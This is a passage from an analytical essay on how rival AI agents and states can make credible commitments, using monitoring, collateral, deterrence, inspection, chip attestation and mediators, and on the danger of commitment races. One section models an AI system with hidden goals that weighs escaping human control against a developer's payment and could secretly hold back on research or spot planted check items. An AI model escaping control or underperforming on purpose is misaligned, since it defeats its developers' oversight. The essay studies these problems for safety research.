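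An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to relax the third step. If the agent misjudges the value of its later choice by at most some amount, a modification can look better than leaving itself alone by at most that amount. The paper then argues that in an agent that learns from experience, such errors average out to zero over time, given further conditions on how its choices in different situations are related. It shows no sign of review, so its proofs deserve caution. Even if the proofs are right, errors that average zero can still include occasional large ones, and a single large error could end a deal if it led the agent to replace itself with something that seizes the resources.

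The general theory is unfinished. In *coherent care*, Demski says he has had trouble narrowing his ideas for the next tiling theorem down to an achievable step. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, his current project is to work out when one logical inductor should trust another. The first inductor represents human progress in science and philosophy, and the second represents progress in AI. A rival deciding whether to rely on an agent's successors faces much the same question.

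### Keeping a fixed core

An agent could also avoid the problem by never changing its core, the part that approves its actions. It would still improve its knowledge, forecasts and skills, but would pass the same core to every successor. This is Slepnev's exact-copy program, applied only to the core. The core never has to approve a new version of itself, and the rival can examine the core once instead of at every handover.

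The agent might also restrict itself to changes that are easy to check. Despite Rice's theorem, engineers already verify useful facts about large programs, mostly by choosing designs that make this possible. Defenders of the work on the Löbian obstacle reply that such methods examine a design that already exists. A parent that wants a lasting promise must vouch for designs that later generations haven't thought of yet, and Löb's theorem blocks the obvious argument that good reasoners will build only good reasoners. A fixed core reduces the need for this argument, because later generations don't design the core.

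A fixed core can bind an agent's successor to a promise only if the core controls what the successor does. Suppose the core blocks any seizure of resources unless the rival has already broken the deal. If a forecasting module wrongly reports a breach, the core will allow a seizure while still following its rule. In a system that learns its own methods, it may be impossible to tell which parts influence its choices, and therefore where the core ends. A fixed core also keeps any faults it started with. If the agent's owner can replace the core, the rival must also judge whether the owner can be trusted.

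## Can inspection, collateral or threatened retaliation replace full verification?

In the sharing game, seizing gives an agent exactly 1 more than sharing, whatever the other side does. A rival that can't read the agent's code could still try to cancel out that gain. Suppose the rival detects a seizure with probability *m*, and the seizer then loses *F*. The agent's expected gain from seizing is then 1 − *mF*, so a rational agent shares if *mF* is at least 1. If the rival catches one seizure in four, the penalty must be at least 4, and if it catches one in ten, at least 10. The rival needs to know little about the agent's goals except that the agent would mind losing *F*.

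Monitors sometimes accuse honest agents. If an agent that shares still loses *F* with probability *f*, the condition becomes (*m* − *f*)*F* ≥ 1. If cheating changes nothing the rival can observe, *m* equals *f* and no penalty is large enough. With *m* at 0.5 and *f* at 0.1, a penalty of 2.5 is enough, and an honest agent loses an average of 0.25 out of the 2 it gets from mutual sharing. With *f* at 0.4, the penalty has to be 10, so an honest agent loses 4 on average and would be better off with no deal. If the penalty destroys value, a deal is worth having only if *m* is at least 1.5 times *f*. A fine paid to the other side wouldn't destroy value, but it would give each side a reason to invent accusations.

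A fixed penalty may also be too small to deter cheating when a rare opportunity offers a very large gain. If a rival catches half of all cheats and the penalty is 20, the expected penalty is 10, so an agent has no reason to cheat for a smaller gain. But it can share a thousand times and then seize the resources on the one occasion when seizing them is worth 1,000. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the main weakness of relying on monitoring and punishment, and cites a $20 million loss caused by someone exploiting lopsided payoffs in a commitment system.

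### Ending cooperation after a breach

The simplest penalty is to stop cooperating. As in the repeated two-step game, if each side threatens to respond to any breach by seizing in every later round, sharing continues as long as each round counts for at least a third as much as the one before.

False alarms make this harder. Suppose neither side sees the other's move, and both see only a shared alarm. It sounds with probability *m* after a seizure and *f* after a round in which both share, and cooperation ends for good the first time it sounds. Let *w* be the weight of each round relative to the one before. The value *V* of the arrangement to an honest agent satisfies *V* = 2 + *w*(1 − *f*)*V*, so

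*V* = 2/[1 − *w*(1 − *f*)].

Seizing once gains 1 and raises the chance of an alarm by *m* − *f*, which costs the agent *w*(*m* − *f*)*V*. Sharing is at least as good if

*w* ≥ 1/(1 + 2*m* − 3*f*).

| Chance of catching a cheat | Chance of a false alarm | Smallest *w* that sustains sharing | Value of the deal when *w* is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 20 |
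| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.59 | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.91 | no sharing |

A 10 per cent false-alarm rate barely changes the smallest *w* when the alarm catches every cheat, but it cuts the value of the deal by nearly half. Two rivals who never cheat have only a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten rounds without an alarm.

Both sides can do much better if they forgive. In the second row of the table, if they seize for just one round after an alarm and then resume sharing, the value of the deal rises from 10.5 to 18.3. Neither side has a reason to cheat, because a cheater gains 1 but loses about 1.5 in expected future sharing. Edward Green and Robert Porter used similar reasoning in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) to explain price wars among firms that can't see one another's output. In their model, the firms fight a price war whenever prices fall far enough,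 even though they all know that nobody has cheated, because ignoring these false alarms would make cheating profitable.

Threatened retaliation works only if both sides see the same signal that one of them may have cheated. If only one side sees it, the other may mistake the punishment for an unprovoked breach and retaliate. A side that gains enough from seizing the resources once may also never need its rival again, so it would lose nothing when cooperation ends.

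### Staged exchange and collateral

Rivals with only one deal to make can divide it into steps. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling imagines two parties who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did. Each worries that if it pays first, the other won't pay. If they take turns making small contributions, neither risks more than one small contribution.

Two rivals can split the sharing game into 100 steps. At each step, a side that shares loses 0.01 and the other side gains 0.03, and each side stops sharing once the other has withheld. An agent that first withholds at step 40 gains 0.01 but gives up a net 0.02 at each of the 60 remaining steps, or 1.2 in all.

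At step 100, neither side has future gains to lose by withholding, so both withhold. Expecting this, both also withhold at step 99, and so on back to the first step, as in any repeated game of known length. Splitting the deal makes the last-step problem a hundred times smaller but doesn't remove it. If each side also puts down a deposit of slightly more than 0.01, which it is certain to lose if it ever withholds, both will share at step 100. Cheating earlier would then mean losing future gains, so both share throughout. The same exchange made all at once would need a deposit of 1.

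The steps could also shrink, each half the size of the one before. If no step is the last, a party that cheats always gains the size of one step and loses twice that. In practice there is a smallest possible step, but after ten halvings less than a thousandth of the deal remains.

Some transfers can't be split this way. A secret may be useless until it is complete, and a resource that strengthens its owner may let the side that is ahead after step 60 take the rest by force. Each side must also be able to see that the other has completed a step before taking its own next step.

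The two sides must decide who holds a deposit. Each could hold the other's, as in the ancient practice of exchanging hostages that Schelling mentions. But A may then keep B's deposit, so B has to trust A to return it. The economist Oliver Williamson pointed out in *Credible Commitments* (1983) that a good hostage is therefore worth a great deal to the side that gives it and little to the side that holds it. Alternatively, both sides could leave their deposits with a third party, or with a program on a blockchain (a shared record that no single participant controls) that pays out under fixed conditions. Such a program can be almost impossible to cheat directly, but it relies on reports about the outside world, which may be false, as Sun and colleagues stress. Collateral is also of little use when the prize is larger than everything the cheat could lose, because no one can deposit more than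 they own.

### Threats that are worth making but not worth carrying out

A rival may instead threaten to retaliate after a breach. Schelling treated deterrence as shaping what the other side expects, so a threat succeeds when nobody has to carry it out. But carrying it out usually hurts both sides.

One of Schelling's solutions was to leave the threatener less choice about whether to retaliate. The American garrison in West Berlin was too small to hold the city, but a Soviet attack would have killed enough Americans to make it very hard for the United States to stay out. Another was the "threat that leaves something to chance". A threat to start a ruinous war deliberately over a minor breach is hard to believe, but a rival might believe that a state would take steps that could get out of control. If the cheat would lose 100 in the war, a 2 per cent risk of war gives it an expected loss of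 2, enough to deter a seizure worth 1. Schelling also insisted that a threat needs an accompanying assurance, because a rival that expects punishment whether or not it complies has no reason to comply. This is again the case where *m* equals *f*.

Gregory Kavka described the underlying problem in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). Suppose a state can prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, but retaliation would kill many innocent people and achieve nothing. It then seems right to form the intention and wrong to act on it. Kavka argued that a fully rational and moral agent that saw this could not form the intention, and might even have a duty to corrupt itself until it could.

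The same paradox arises for an agent that cares only about its own payoff. Suppose that if the agent shares, there is an even chance that its rival will seize the resources, reducing the agent's payoff from 2 to −1. The agent's expected loss is then 1.5. A sincere threat to retaliate would cut the chance of seizure to 2 per cent, but carrying it out would reduce the agent's payoff by another 10. The expected loss with the threat is 0.02 × 13, or 0.26, so the threat is worth making. But if the rival seizes anyway, the agent would lose another 10 by retaliating and recover nothing.

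Gauthier argued in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) that an agent should judge a plan as a whole. If it was rational to form the intention, it is rational to act on it, even when the threat has failed. David Lewis disagreed in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984). He thought it could be rational to become someone who would retaliate, yet irrational to retaliate, much as Parfit said of useful dispositions in general. Gauthier abandoned his earlier view of threats in 1994, when he proposed a test that supports keeping a costly promise but not carrying out a failed threat.

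If an agent follows the later test, its rival should expect it to punish a breach only if punishing would do the agent little harm, would protect a reputation it will need later, or can no longer be stopped. Automatic retaliation is credible, but every false alarm triggers a real attack. A rival can also use it to extort a larger share, and both sides may bind themselves to such threats at the same time.

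### When cheating can be hidden

*Known Unknowns* (Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, 2014) examines what happens when one state can build up its strength, possibly in secret, and another can attack to prevent it. The threat of attack deters a visible build-up and keeps the peace, but if the build-up wouldn't be visible, the suspicious state may attack without proof.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Arming lowers B's payoff by 0.1. If A doesn't attack, an armed B later takes an extra 0.4 from A. An attack prevents this but lowers A's payoff by 0.1 and B's by 0.3. A finds proof of arming with probability *m* if B arms, and never if B doesn't.

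Suppose A attacks only when it has proof. B's expected payoff from arming is then −0.1 − 0.3*m* + 0.4(1 − *m*), which simplifies to 0.3 − 0.7*m*. This is negative when *m* is above 43 per cent, so B stays unarmed and A has no reason to attack.

Now suppose *m* is 20 per cent. B would gain 0.16 by arming, so A can't safely wait for proof. But if A were certain to attack, B would save the cost of arming, and A would have nothing to attack. In the only equilibrium, both sides act at random.

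1. With no proof in hand, A is willing to hold back only if it puts the chance that B has armed at no more than one in four, because attacking costs 0.1 and an armed B would take 0.4.
2. A's suspicion sits at exactly that level if B arms 29 per cent of the time.
3. B is indifferent between arming and not arming if A attacks 62 per cent of the time when it has no proof.

A attacks in about 64 per cent of cases, and about two thirds of those attacks hit a B that has not armed. If attacking reduces A's payoff by only 0.04, B arms less often, but the chance that A attacks an unarmed B rises from 43 to 54 per cent. Debs and Monteiro also conclude from their own model that more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that aren't arming. They use this result to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

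### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply deterrence to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They propose that any state making an aggressive bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and then to wider hostilities.

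Under the proposal, each state must be able to see what the other is doing and do enough damage to make racing unattractive, without having to trust the other's promises. Critics doubt that states have either ability.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, first considers what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks had suggested that the trigger be the point at which thousands of AI systems do fully automated AI research, a stage he expected to last months and be visible to rivals. MIRI replies that this stage could go too fast for anyone to respond, and that the approach to it has no clear boundary, since each new model speeds up human researchers a little more. A state could stop just short of whatever its rival would be willing to attack. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* similarly argues that nuclear weapons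 had clearer limits than AI, that nuclear activity was easier to see, and that each side could count on being able to retaliate. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), from AI Frontiers, makes poor visibility its main objection.

Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would give it a better view of its rival's activities. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish breaches it can't detect, and it would need the inspections to detect them. It would have to threaten other targets, such as assets unrelated to dangerous AI, and then decide how far to trust inspections obtained by force.

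It is just as doubtful that sabotage would be a large enough penalty. Developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy, and Stuxnet, the computer worm that broke Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Sabotage may therefore only delay a project. If an unassailable lead is worth 100 to a state and sabotage would remove a tenth of that value, a rival with an even chance of detecting the attempt imposes an expected loss of only 5. Deterring the state would take a penalty of 200, so the rival would have to threaten punishment well beyond the AI project itself, which would increase the danger of war.

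Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, respond that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. They argue that states will be drawn to sabotage with or without a doctrine, so the useful question is how to stabilise the situation. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who hopes for no sabotage at all, but it doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would prevent a race. Debs and Monteiro's model suggests that it might not. The model predicts attacks on suspicion when the stakes are high and states can't see clearly what their rivals are doing. Because cyber sabotage is easy, mistaken attacks would be more common, though far less deadly than a mistaken war. If developers learned to protect their projects against cyber sabotage, the threat would depend on missiles alone, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls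 dangerously unstable.

MIRI suggests moving the trigger to something rivals can observe much earlier, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could then detect a breach more reliably and respond before the violator got close to the prize, but they would also have to give up some harmless uses of the same chips.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

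In the example with hidden arming, an innocent B expects to lose 0.18 because A can't tell that B is innocent. B could apparently avoid this loss by opening its bases to inspectors. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states rarely do so.

Their model has a more general version of the condition at the start of this section. B can invest in new weapons at a cost of *k* per period, and each period's investment succeeds with probability *λ*. If it hasn't yet succeeded, A detects it with probability *τ*. The deal creates a surplus of *S*, which both sides lose if B's cheating comes to light. Success would leave B better off by *G* than punishment would, and *δ* is the weight on the next period. B can be relied on if

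*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

The left side is the chance that cheating is detected, multiplied by what B could lose. The right side is the temptation to cheat. With *S* at 1, *G* at 5, *k* at 0.1, *δ* at 0.95 and *λ* at 0.1, A must detect a third of B's unfinished efforts to arm. If B can arm twice as fast, A must detect 87 per cent of them.

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether B was arming, some imperfect level of inspection would always support a deal, however strong the temptation to arm. But inspectors who check a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. In the earlier example, A must detect arming 43 per cent of the time, and attacking costs it 0.1. Suppose that access which gives A a detection rate of *m* also makes an attack worth 0.3*m* more to it. A would then gain by attacking once *m* passed one third, which is below the 43 per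 cent it needs, so no level of access would satisfy both sides. If the access made an attack worth only 0.2*m* more, any detection rate between 43 and 50 per cent would work.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because Saddam Hussein's regime believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow it. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without them. The powers did limit the building of large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. The arms races in the cases Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not measure how much of the spending resulted from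 the trade-off between verification and security.

Better sensors don't necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can make compliance easier to check, but can also make the information they gather more useful for war.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through the trade-off for an imagined agreement in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any AI training run that used more than a set amount of computation. Large training runs need many chips and a lot of power, so they are fairly easy to notice. But to confirm that a run stayed below the limit, monitors might need records of how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and what they were doing. Those records could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computers and which facilities do secret work. If a state withholds them,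 its rival becomes more suspicious and asks for more access, which makes the first state even more anxious.

Two other difficulties in Daley's account don't involve secrecy. As training methods improve, a run below the limit may produce a system the limit was meant to prevent. And a monitor that discovers a banned run after someone has copied the finished model gives no warning. Daley also assumes that both sides want the agreement, and accepts that a state expecting a decisive lead would not want it.

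How much doubt to accept is partly a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number followed from what seismographs could detect. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

### Proving which code ran

A state would have less to fear from an inspection that revealed only one fact. There are two main ways to limit an inspection like this when the fact is about computation.

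One method runs code in a sealed area of a chip, called a *trusted execution environment* or enclave, where even the computer's owner can't read or alter it. *Attestation* is how the chip proves to outsiders what it is running.

1. The owner loads a program into the enclave.
2. The chip calculates the program's fingerprint, a short number that would almost certainly come out differently if anyone changed the program.
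3. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
4. The rival checks the signature, and compares the fingerprint with that of the code it has already examined.

The theory of programs that read each other leaves a gap, because a rival could display FairBot and run something else. Attestation can make it much more likely that the code on display is the code that runs. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, report that attestation slows the work by less than 7 per cent on one recent generation of Nvidia chips. They also note that attackers have extracted secrets from enclaves by measuring timing and patterns of memory use. Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which may be difficult for two states if the manufacturer is based in one of them.

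Attestation shows which code ran but not what that code will do. The rival can prove how a program as short as FairBot will behave. For a large neural network, however, the fingerprint confirms only that its billions of weights have not changed. Attestation also does not show whether the program's inputs are true, whether the owner is running a different program elsewhere, or whether the owner will follow the program's decision.

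The other way is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which proves mathematically that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing the secret data in it. It doesn't depend on the chip, but it takes much more computation. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that such methods could handle a network the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, at 10 to 20 times the usual running time. Reports that are harmless individually can also reveal sensitive information when combined. Daley warns that repeated attestations, together with power use and satellite images, could show how often a laboratory runs experiments.

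Enclaves might also let A inspect B's records without keeping them. Schlegel and Sun discuss a spy who wants to sell a list of names. The buyer won't pay before seeing the list, and won't need to pay afterwards. They can trade if the buyer sends a program to read the list inside an enclave and erase everything should the buyer decline. A's inspectors could similarly use a program that examines all of B's records, reports only whether B complied, and deletes the rest. That would ease the trade-off for computer records, but not for inspectors who walk through a base.

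### Mediators for agents that cannot read each other

Two agents that can't understand each other could use an arbitrator that understands both. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* considers one with far more computing power than the AI systems it examines, whose only job would be to judge whether each system's commitments were sincere. Rivals might accept this more readily than a ruler that punished them, especially if they had built the arbitrator together and watched each other do so.

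It isn't clear how powerful the arbitrator would have to be. Even for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, researchers who have mapped all the connections still mostly can't explain its behaviour from the map. Leskelä expects that an arbitrator would rely partly on an agent's history and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour. The arbitrator would also have to use up less than the deals it made possible were worth, which in the sharing game means less than 4 for the two sides together.

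A less demanding option is a chain of trust. Agent A may trust B because they share components, and B may trust C because they have dealt with each other before, so B can vouch for C when A asks. But each added link makes the chain less reliable, as each handover to a successor does. If each link is 90 per cent reliable and failures are independent, a chain of eleven links is already too long for the first mover in the sharing game to rely on.

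Mediators have interests as well. An agent that plans to seize can gain 1 from a false certificate, so it would pay the mediator a bribe of up to 1. Sun and colleagues think such bribes would carry little risk, because no single agent could prove that the mediator had lied. They add that a mediator can profit from seeing everyone's plans first. On blockchains, those who decide the order of transactions already do this by placing their own trades just before or after other people's.

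Some researchers have tried to make the mediator simple enough to verify. Ondras, in *Lean-Verified Handshake*, describes a wrapper that lets agents declare whether they will cooperate and binds them to their declarations. A computer-checked proof shows that declaring cooperation is never worse than declaring defection, and sometimes better. The proof covers stag hunts, in which cooperation is already the best reply to cooperation, but not the Prisoner's Dilemma. A deposit could make the result apply to the sharing game, which becomes a stag hunt if a lone seizer forfeits more than 1. The wrapper also needs a truthful source of information about what the agents have done, so it does not solve the problem of the dishonest mediator.

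### Deals with AI systems whose goals nobody can check

In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny and colleagues propose bargaining with AI systems that may secretly have goals their developers did not intend. Such a system might admit to having these goals, or help with safety research, in return for something it wants. The developers can't verify the system's goals, so a deal has to work whatever those goals are.

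Suppose an AI system believes it has probability *s* of escaping human control and getting an outcome worth *G* to it. The developers offer it a payment worth *P*, and it believes with probability *q* that they will pay. If failing to escape and not being paid are both worth 0 to it, it should accept the offer when *qP* is more than *sG*. If *G* is 100, *P* is 5 and *s* is 2 per cent, *q* has to be above 40 per cent. If *s* is 6 per cent, the system should refuse even if it is certain of being paid. Such deals therefore suit systems that would probably fail if they rebelled, and developers have to make the offer before the systems grow more capable.

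What the developers buy also matters. If the system points out a flaw in their security, they can check the flaw before paying, so they don't have to trust the system. If it promises to do its best at research they can't evaluate, it can hold back with little chance of detection. The developers could divide such work into pieces and mix in some whose answers they already know, but this fails if the system can recognize those pieces.

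If payment comes on delivery, the people move second, so their promise is the one that needs support. Stastny and colleagues regard this as a basic bottleneck. The system can't sue or hold a deposit, and most of what it knows comes from the people who trained it, who could show it forged evidence of a generous offer as a test. Staff also leave, and their replacements may not feel bound by what they said. Stastny and colleagues suggest legal precedents and a norm against lying to AI systems. Developers could also place the payment with an independent trustee, or in a program that the system can read and that pays when outsiders confirm delivery. The system would still need reason to believe that the trustee exists and that the program it was shown is the one in use. If the developers control every channel it could use to check, even an honest offer may leave *q* too low.

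## What happens when both sides commit to demands and threats?

An agent that can commit to sharing a resource can use the same means to commit to demanding most of it and fighting if refused. Dafoe and colleagues warn that some cooperative abilities are closely related to coercive ones, and the ability to commit is a clear example.

### A demand game over 100 units

Suppose A and B must divide 100 units, and each states a demand. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each side gets what it asked for and they split anything left over equally. If the demands add up to more, the two sides fight, which leaves each with 10 and destroys the other 80.

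If A commits to demanding 80 and B sees this before choosing, B can accept 20 or fight and get 10, so a rational B accepts the 20. But if both sides commit to demanding 60 at the same moment, their demands total 120 and they must fight. Either would then prefer to have asked for 40, but neither can change its demand.

The table shows the payoffs when each side can demand only 40 or 60, with A's payoff first.

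| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 40 | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| A demands 60 | 60, 40 | 10, 10 |

Game theorists call this kind of game *Chicken*, after two drivers who speed towards each other to see who will swerve. A's best choice here depends on what it expects B to do, unlike in the sharing game, where seizing was better whatever the rival did. If A thinks B will demand 60 with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 60 − 50*p* from demanding 60 and 50 − 10*p* from demanding 40, so it should demand 60 if *p* is below one quarter.

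### Commitments that may fail

Schelling saw bargaining largely as a struggle in which each side tries to convince the other that it can't retreat. In one of his examples, union officials stir up their members until the negotiators would lose their posts if they accepted less than $2 an hour. The employer then has to take the demand seriously, even if the negotiators are privately willing to settle for less.

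Attempts to commit to a demand don't always work. Vincent Crawford modelled them in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982). Both sides state their demands, and each then learns what it would lose by backing down, but not what the other would. If the demands conflict, each side either sticks to its own or backs down. According to Dutta's summary in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), disagreement can occur, and every equilibrium carries some risk of it if large losses from backing down are unlikely.

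A simplified version shows why weak commitments make disagreement unavoidable. Suppose each side can try to commit to demanding 60% of the resource. The attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and otherwise the side can back down without penalty. If only one side succeeds, it gets 60% and the other gets 40%. If neither succeeds, they split the resource equally, and if both do, they fight.

If A's attempt to commit succeeds, A gets 60 instead of 50 when B is not committed, but 10 instead of 40 when B is. A failed attempt changes nothing for A. If B is also trying, B is committed with probability *s*, so a successful attempt gains A an average of 10(1 − *s*) − 30*s*, or 10 − 40*s*. This is positive if *s* is below one quarter, and A also gains by trying if B doesn't try, so both sides try. When *s* is 0.2, they fight 4 per cent of the time and get 48.4 each on average, less than the 50 each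 would get if neither tried. When *s* is above one quarter, a side does better not to try if the other is trying, so there is an equilibrium in which only one side tries and they never fight, but the expected split is unequal.

Dutta's later model, in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, makes the difficulty of conceding depend on the two sides' demands. In it, bargainers who know each other well agree at once. As conceding becomes very difficult, the model predicts a single division, which fixes the ratio between the two sides' gains.

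### Precedents in repeated bargaining

In *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, Pei (2025) asks whether the prospect of later bargains makes demands more moderate. In every period, two players divide a new unit of a resource. Each player either stays flexible or pays a small cost to commit to a share of at least half. If only one player commits, that player gets the share it demanded. If both commit to shares that add up to more than the whole unit, that period's unit is destroyed. If both stay flexible, they repeat the last division they reached peacefully, which Pei calls the status quo.

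In a single period, no player would commit to anything less than the whole unit. A player does better by staying flexible than by committing to the status quo share or less. If the status quo is an equal split, a player considering a commitment to 60 per cent would do better to commit to the whole unit with a probability of 60 per cent and otherwise stay flexible. It would get a larger average share against a flexible rival and incur the cost of commitment less often, and it would destroy the unit less often against a committed rival.

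Repeated bargaining has equilibria in which patient players commit to equal shares in almost every period, provided that committing reduces their payoffs only slightly. A player that stays flexible when its rival demands everything loses this period's unit and sets a precedent that leaves it with nothing later. It can protect itself by committing to half. Because both players nearly always do this, a player that demands everything usually destroys the unit and gains nothing.

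Suppose the value of a share is its square root, committing lowers a player's payoff by 1 per cent of the value of a whole unit, and each period counts for 99 per cent as much as the one before. Starting from an equal split, Pei's equations imply that each player commits to half about 97.6 per cent of the time, stays flexible 2.4 per cent of the time, and demands everything about once in 7,000 periods.

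Pei proves that these equilibria exist, but not that players will reach one, and wasteful equilibria also exist. The result also depends on a long series of future bargains, so it doesn't help two rivals who are dividing everything they will ever share in a single bargain.

### The race to commit first

In a single bargain, each side wants to commit before the other does. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this can push agents into commitments they have barely thought about. In his account, an agent that cares only about the consequences of its choices, and not about how the situation arose, will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and will itself give in to any threat it believes.

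An agent comes second in this race if it learns of its rival's commitment before making its own, regardless of which agent commits first in time. It can learn of the commitment just by working out what the rival will do, so thinking about the rival can be a disadvantage. Kokotajlo adds that adopting updateless decision theory is like making many commitments at once, so agents may have a strong incentive to adopt it early.

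An agent may also refuse to look at its rival's commitments. If A knows that B will look before choosing, A can commit to demanding 80 and leave B with 20. B can instead demand 50 without looking. It then gets 50 if A has left that much and 10 if not, which is better on average than 20 when the chance that A has left enough is above one quarter. If A can tell that B won't look, A also has no reason to demand 80. But A can refuse to look too, and if both demand too much, they fight, although either would have given way if it had looked.

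Commitments made with good intentions can still be dangerous. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies, but define bullying differently. One objects to any demand above the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains compared with fighting. The other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which makes each side's gain proportional to the largest gain it could have got.

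Suppose B has no use for more than 50 of the 100 units. The Nash solution gives each side 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 63.3 and B 36.7, because A could gain up to 80 over fighting and B only up to 40. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands add up to 113.3, so they fight, and each thinks the other's demand was unfair.

### Policies against extortion

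One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure is to commit before they are that wise. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, who know that giving in to one bully invites others. He answers that machines might find it much easier to make devastating commitments, by altering their own code, and might have less reason to worry about their reputation. He holds the argument tentatively and isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

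B could adopt a policy of refusing anything below 50. If A learns of this before committing to a demand, it has no reason to demand more than 50, because it gets 50 from a fair demand and only 10 from demanding 80. But the policy is also an early commitment, so it leads to a fight if A has already committed to demanding more, or honestly thinks its fair share is more than 50.

In 2013 Yudkowsky suggested a softer policy of accepting unfair offers just rarely enough that nobody gains by making them. If A demands 80, B gives in slightly less than 57 per cent of the time, so that A expects slightly less than 50. If A demands 63.3 because it uses the other definition of fairness, B gives in just under three quarters of the time. The risk of a fight then falls from certainty to about one in four, and it would be smaller if the two views of fairness were closer.

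*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally claimed that an agent can resist a rival's influence by committing itself before simulating the rival. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. This left the more modest claim that the proposed solution would stop a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster.

### When the rival cannot verify a commitment

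Suppose A has bound itself to demanding 80, but B can't check this and assigns it probability *q*. B gets 20 from giving in. Holding out gets B 10 if A is committed and 50 if A is bluffing, so B expects 10*q* + 50(1 − *q*) from holding out and should give in only if *q* is above three quarters. A's word alone won't persuade B, because A could say the same thing if it were bluffing.

If B holds out, A gets 10, when it could have had 50 without the commitment. In the sharing game, a binding promise that the rival didn't believe left both sides with 0, the same as if nobody had promised anything. A demand that B doesn't believe leaves A worse off than making no demand, because A still has to fight.

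Better verification would prevent this fight, but it would do so by making B accept 20. The inspection methods that make a promise to share credible can also make an extortionate threat credible. B may therefore have good reason to keep A from proving what it has committed to.

### Bargaining with partial commitments

Real agents can also commit in stages. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) describes two AI systems that each end up with a program to bargain for them. *T* is the time when both sides first know which single program the other has committed to.

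Before *T*, each side can commit to some limits on its program, such as never accepting less than half. It can also open or close a channel for learning about the other side's commitments, or spend time thinking and developing better ways to commit. Its early commitments may be indirect, such as handing its remaining decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory.

After *T*, the programs credibly report their demands and what they will do if bargaining fails. If the demands are compatible, the two sides divide the resource. Otherwise, each program follows its stated policy, which might be to fight or to leave the resource alone. Programs can make conditional demands. One of DiGiovanni's example programs demands everything if it can prove that the rival's program would eventually accept, and otherwise demands at least half.

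An agent can gain time by temporarily blocking itself from seeing a rival's commitments. Suppose A wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet commit to it credibly. B might bind itself to a high demand before then, but only if it expects this to influence A. If A shows that it won't see B's commitments until its own program is ready, B has no reason to hurry. The tactic is risky because B might do the same.

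In the model, all commitments are fully credible and neither side has private information. DiGiovanni expects, but has not shown, that relaxing these assumptions would not change which remedies look most promising.

The model also doesn't assume a Nash equilibrium, which would usually require each side to predict the other correctly. In the 100-unit game, suppose each side thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other will demand 60. Both then demand 60, which is a good choice given their beliefs, but the beliefs are wrong and they fight. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side demands 60 a quarter of the time, so they fight in only one case in 16.

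Agents with so much at stake would normally try to find out more about each other, but here they may avoid it, because a rival who knows that the other side has looked has reason to demand more. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that rational players can learn to play something close to an equilibrium in a long repeated game, if their initial beliefs don't rule out what actually happens. Rivals in a single high-stakes bargain have no earlier rounds to learn from. But if we don't assume equilibrium, the model makes few definite predictions until we specify what each side believes.

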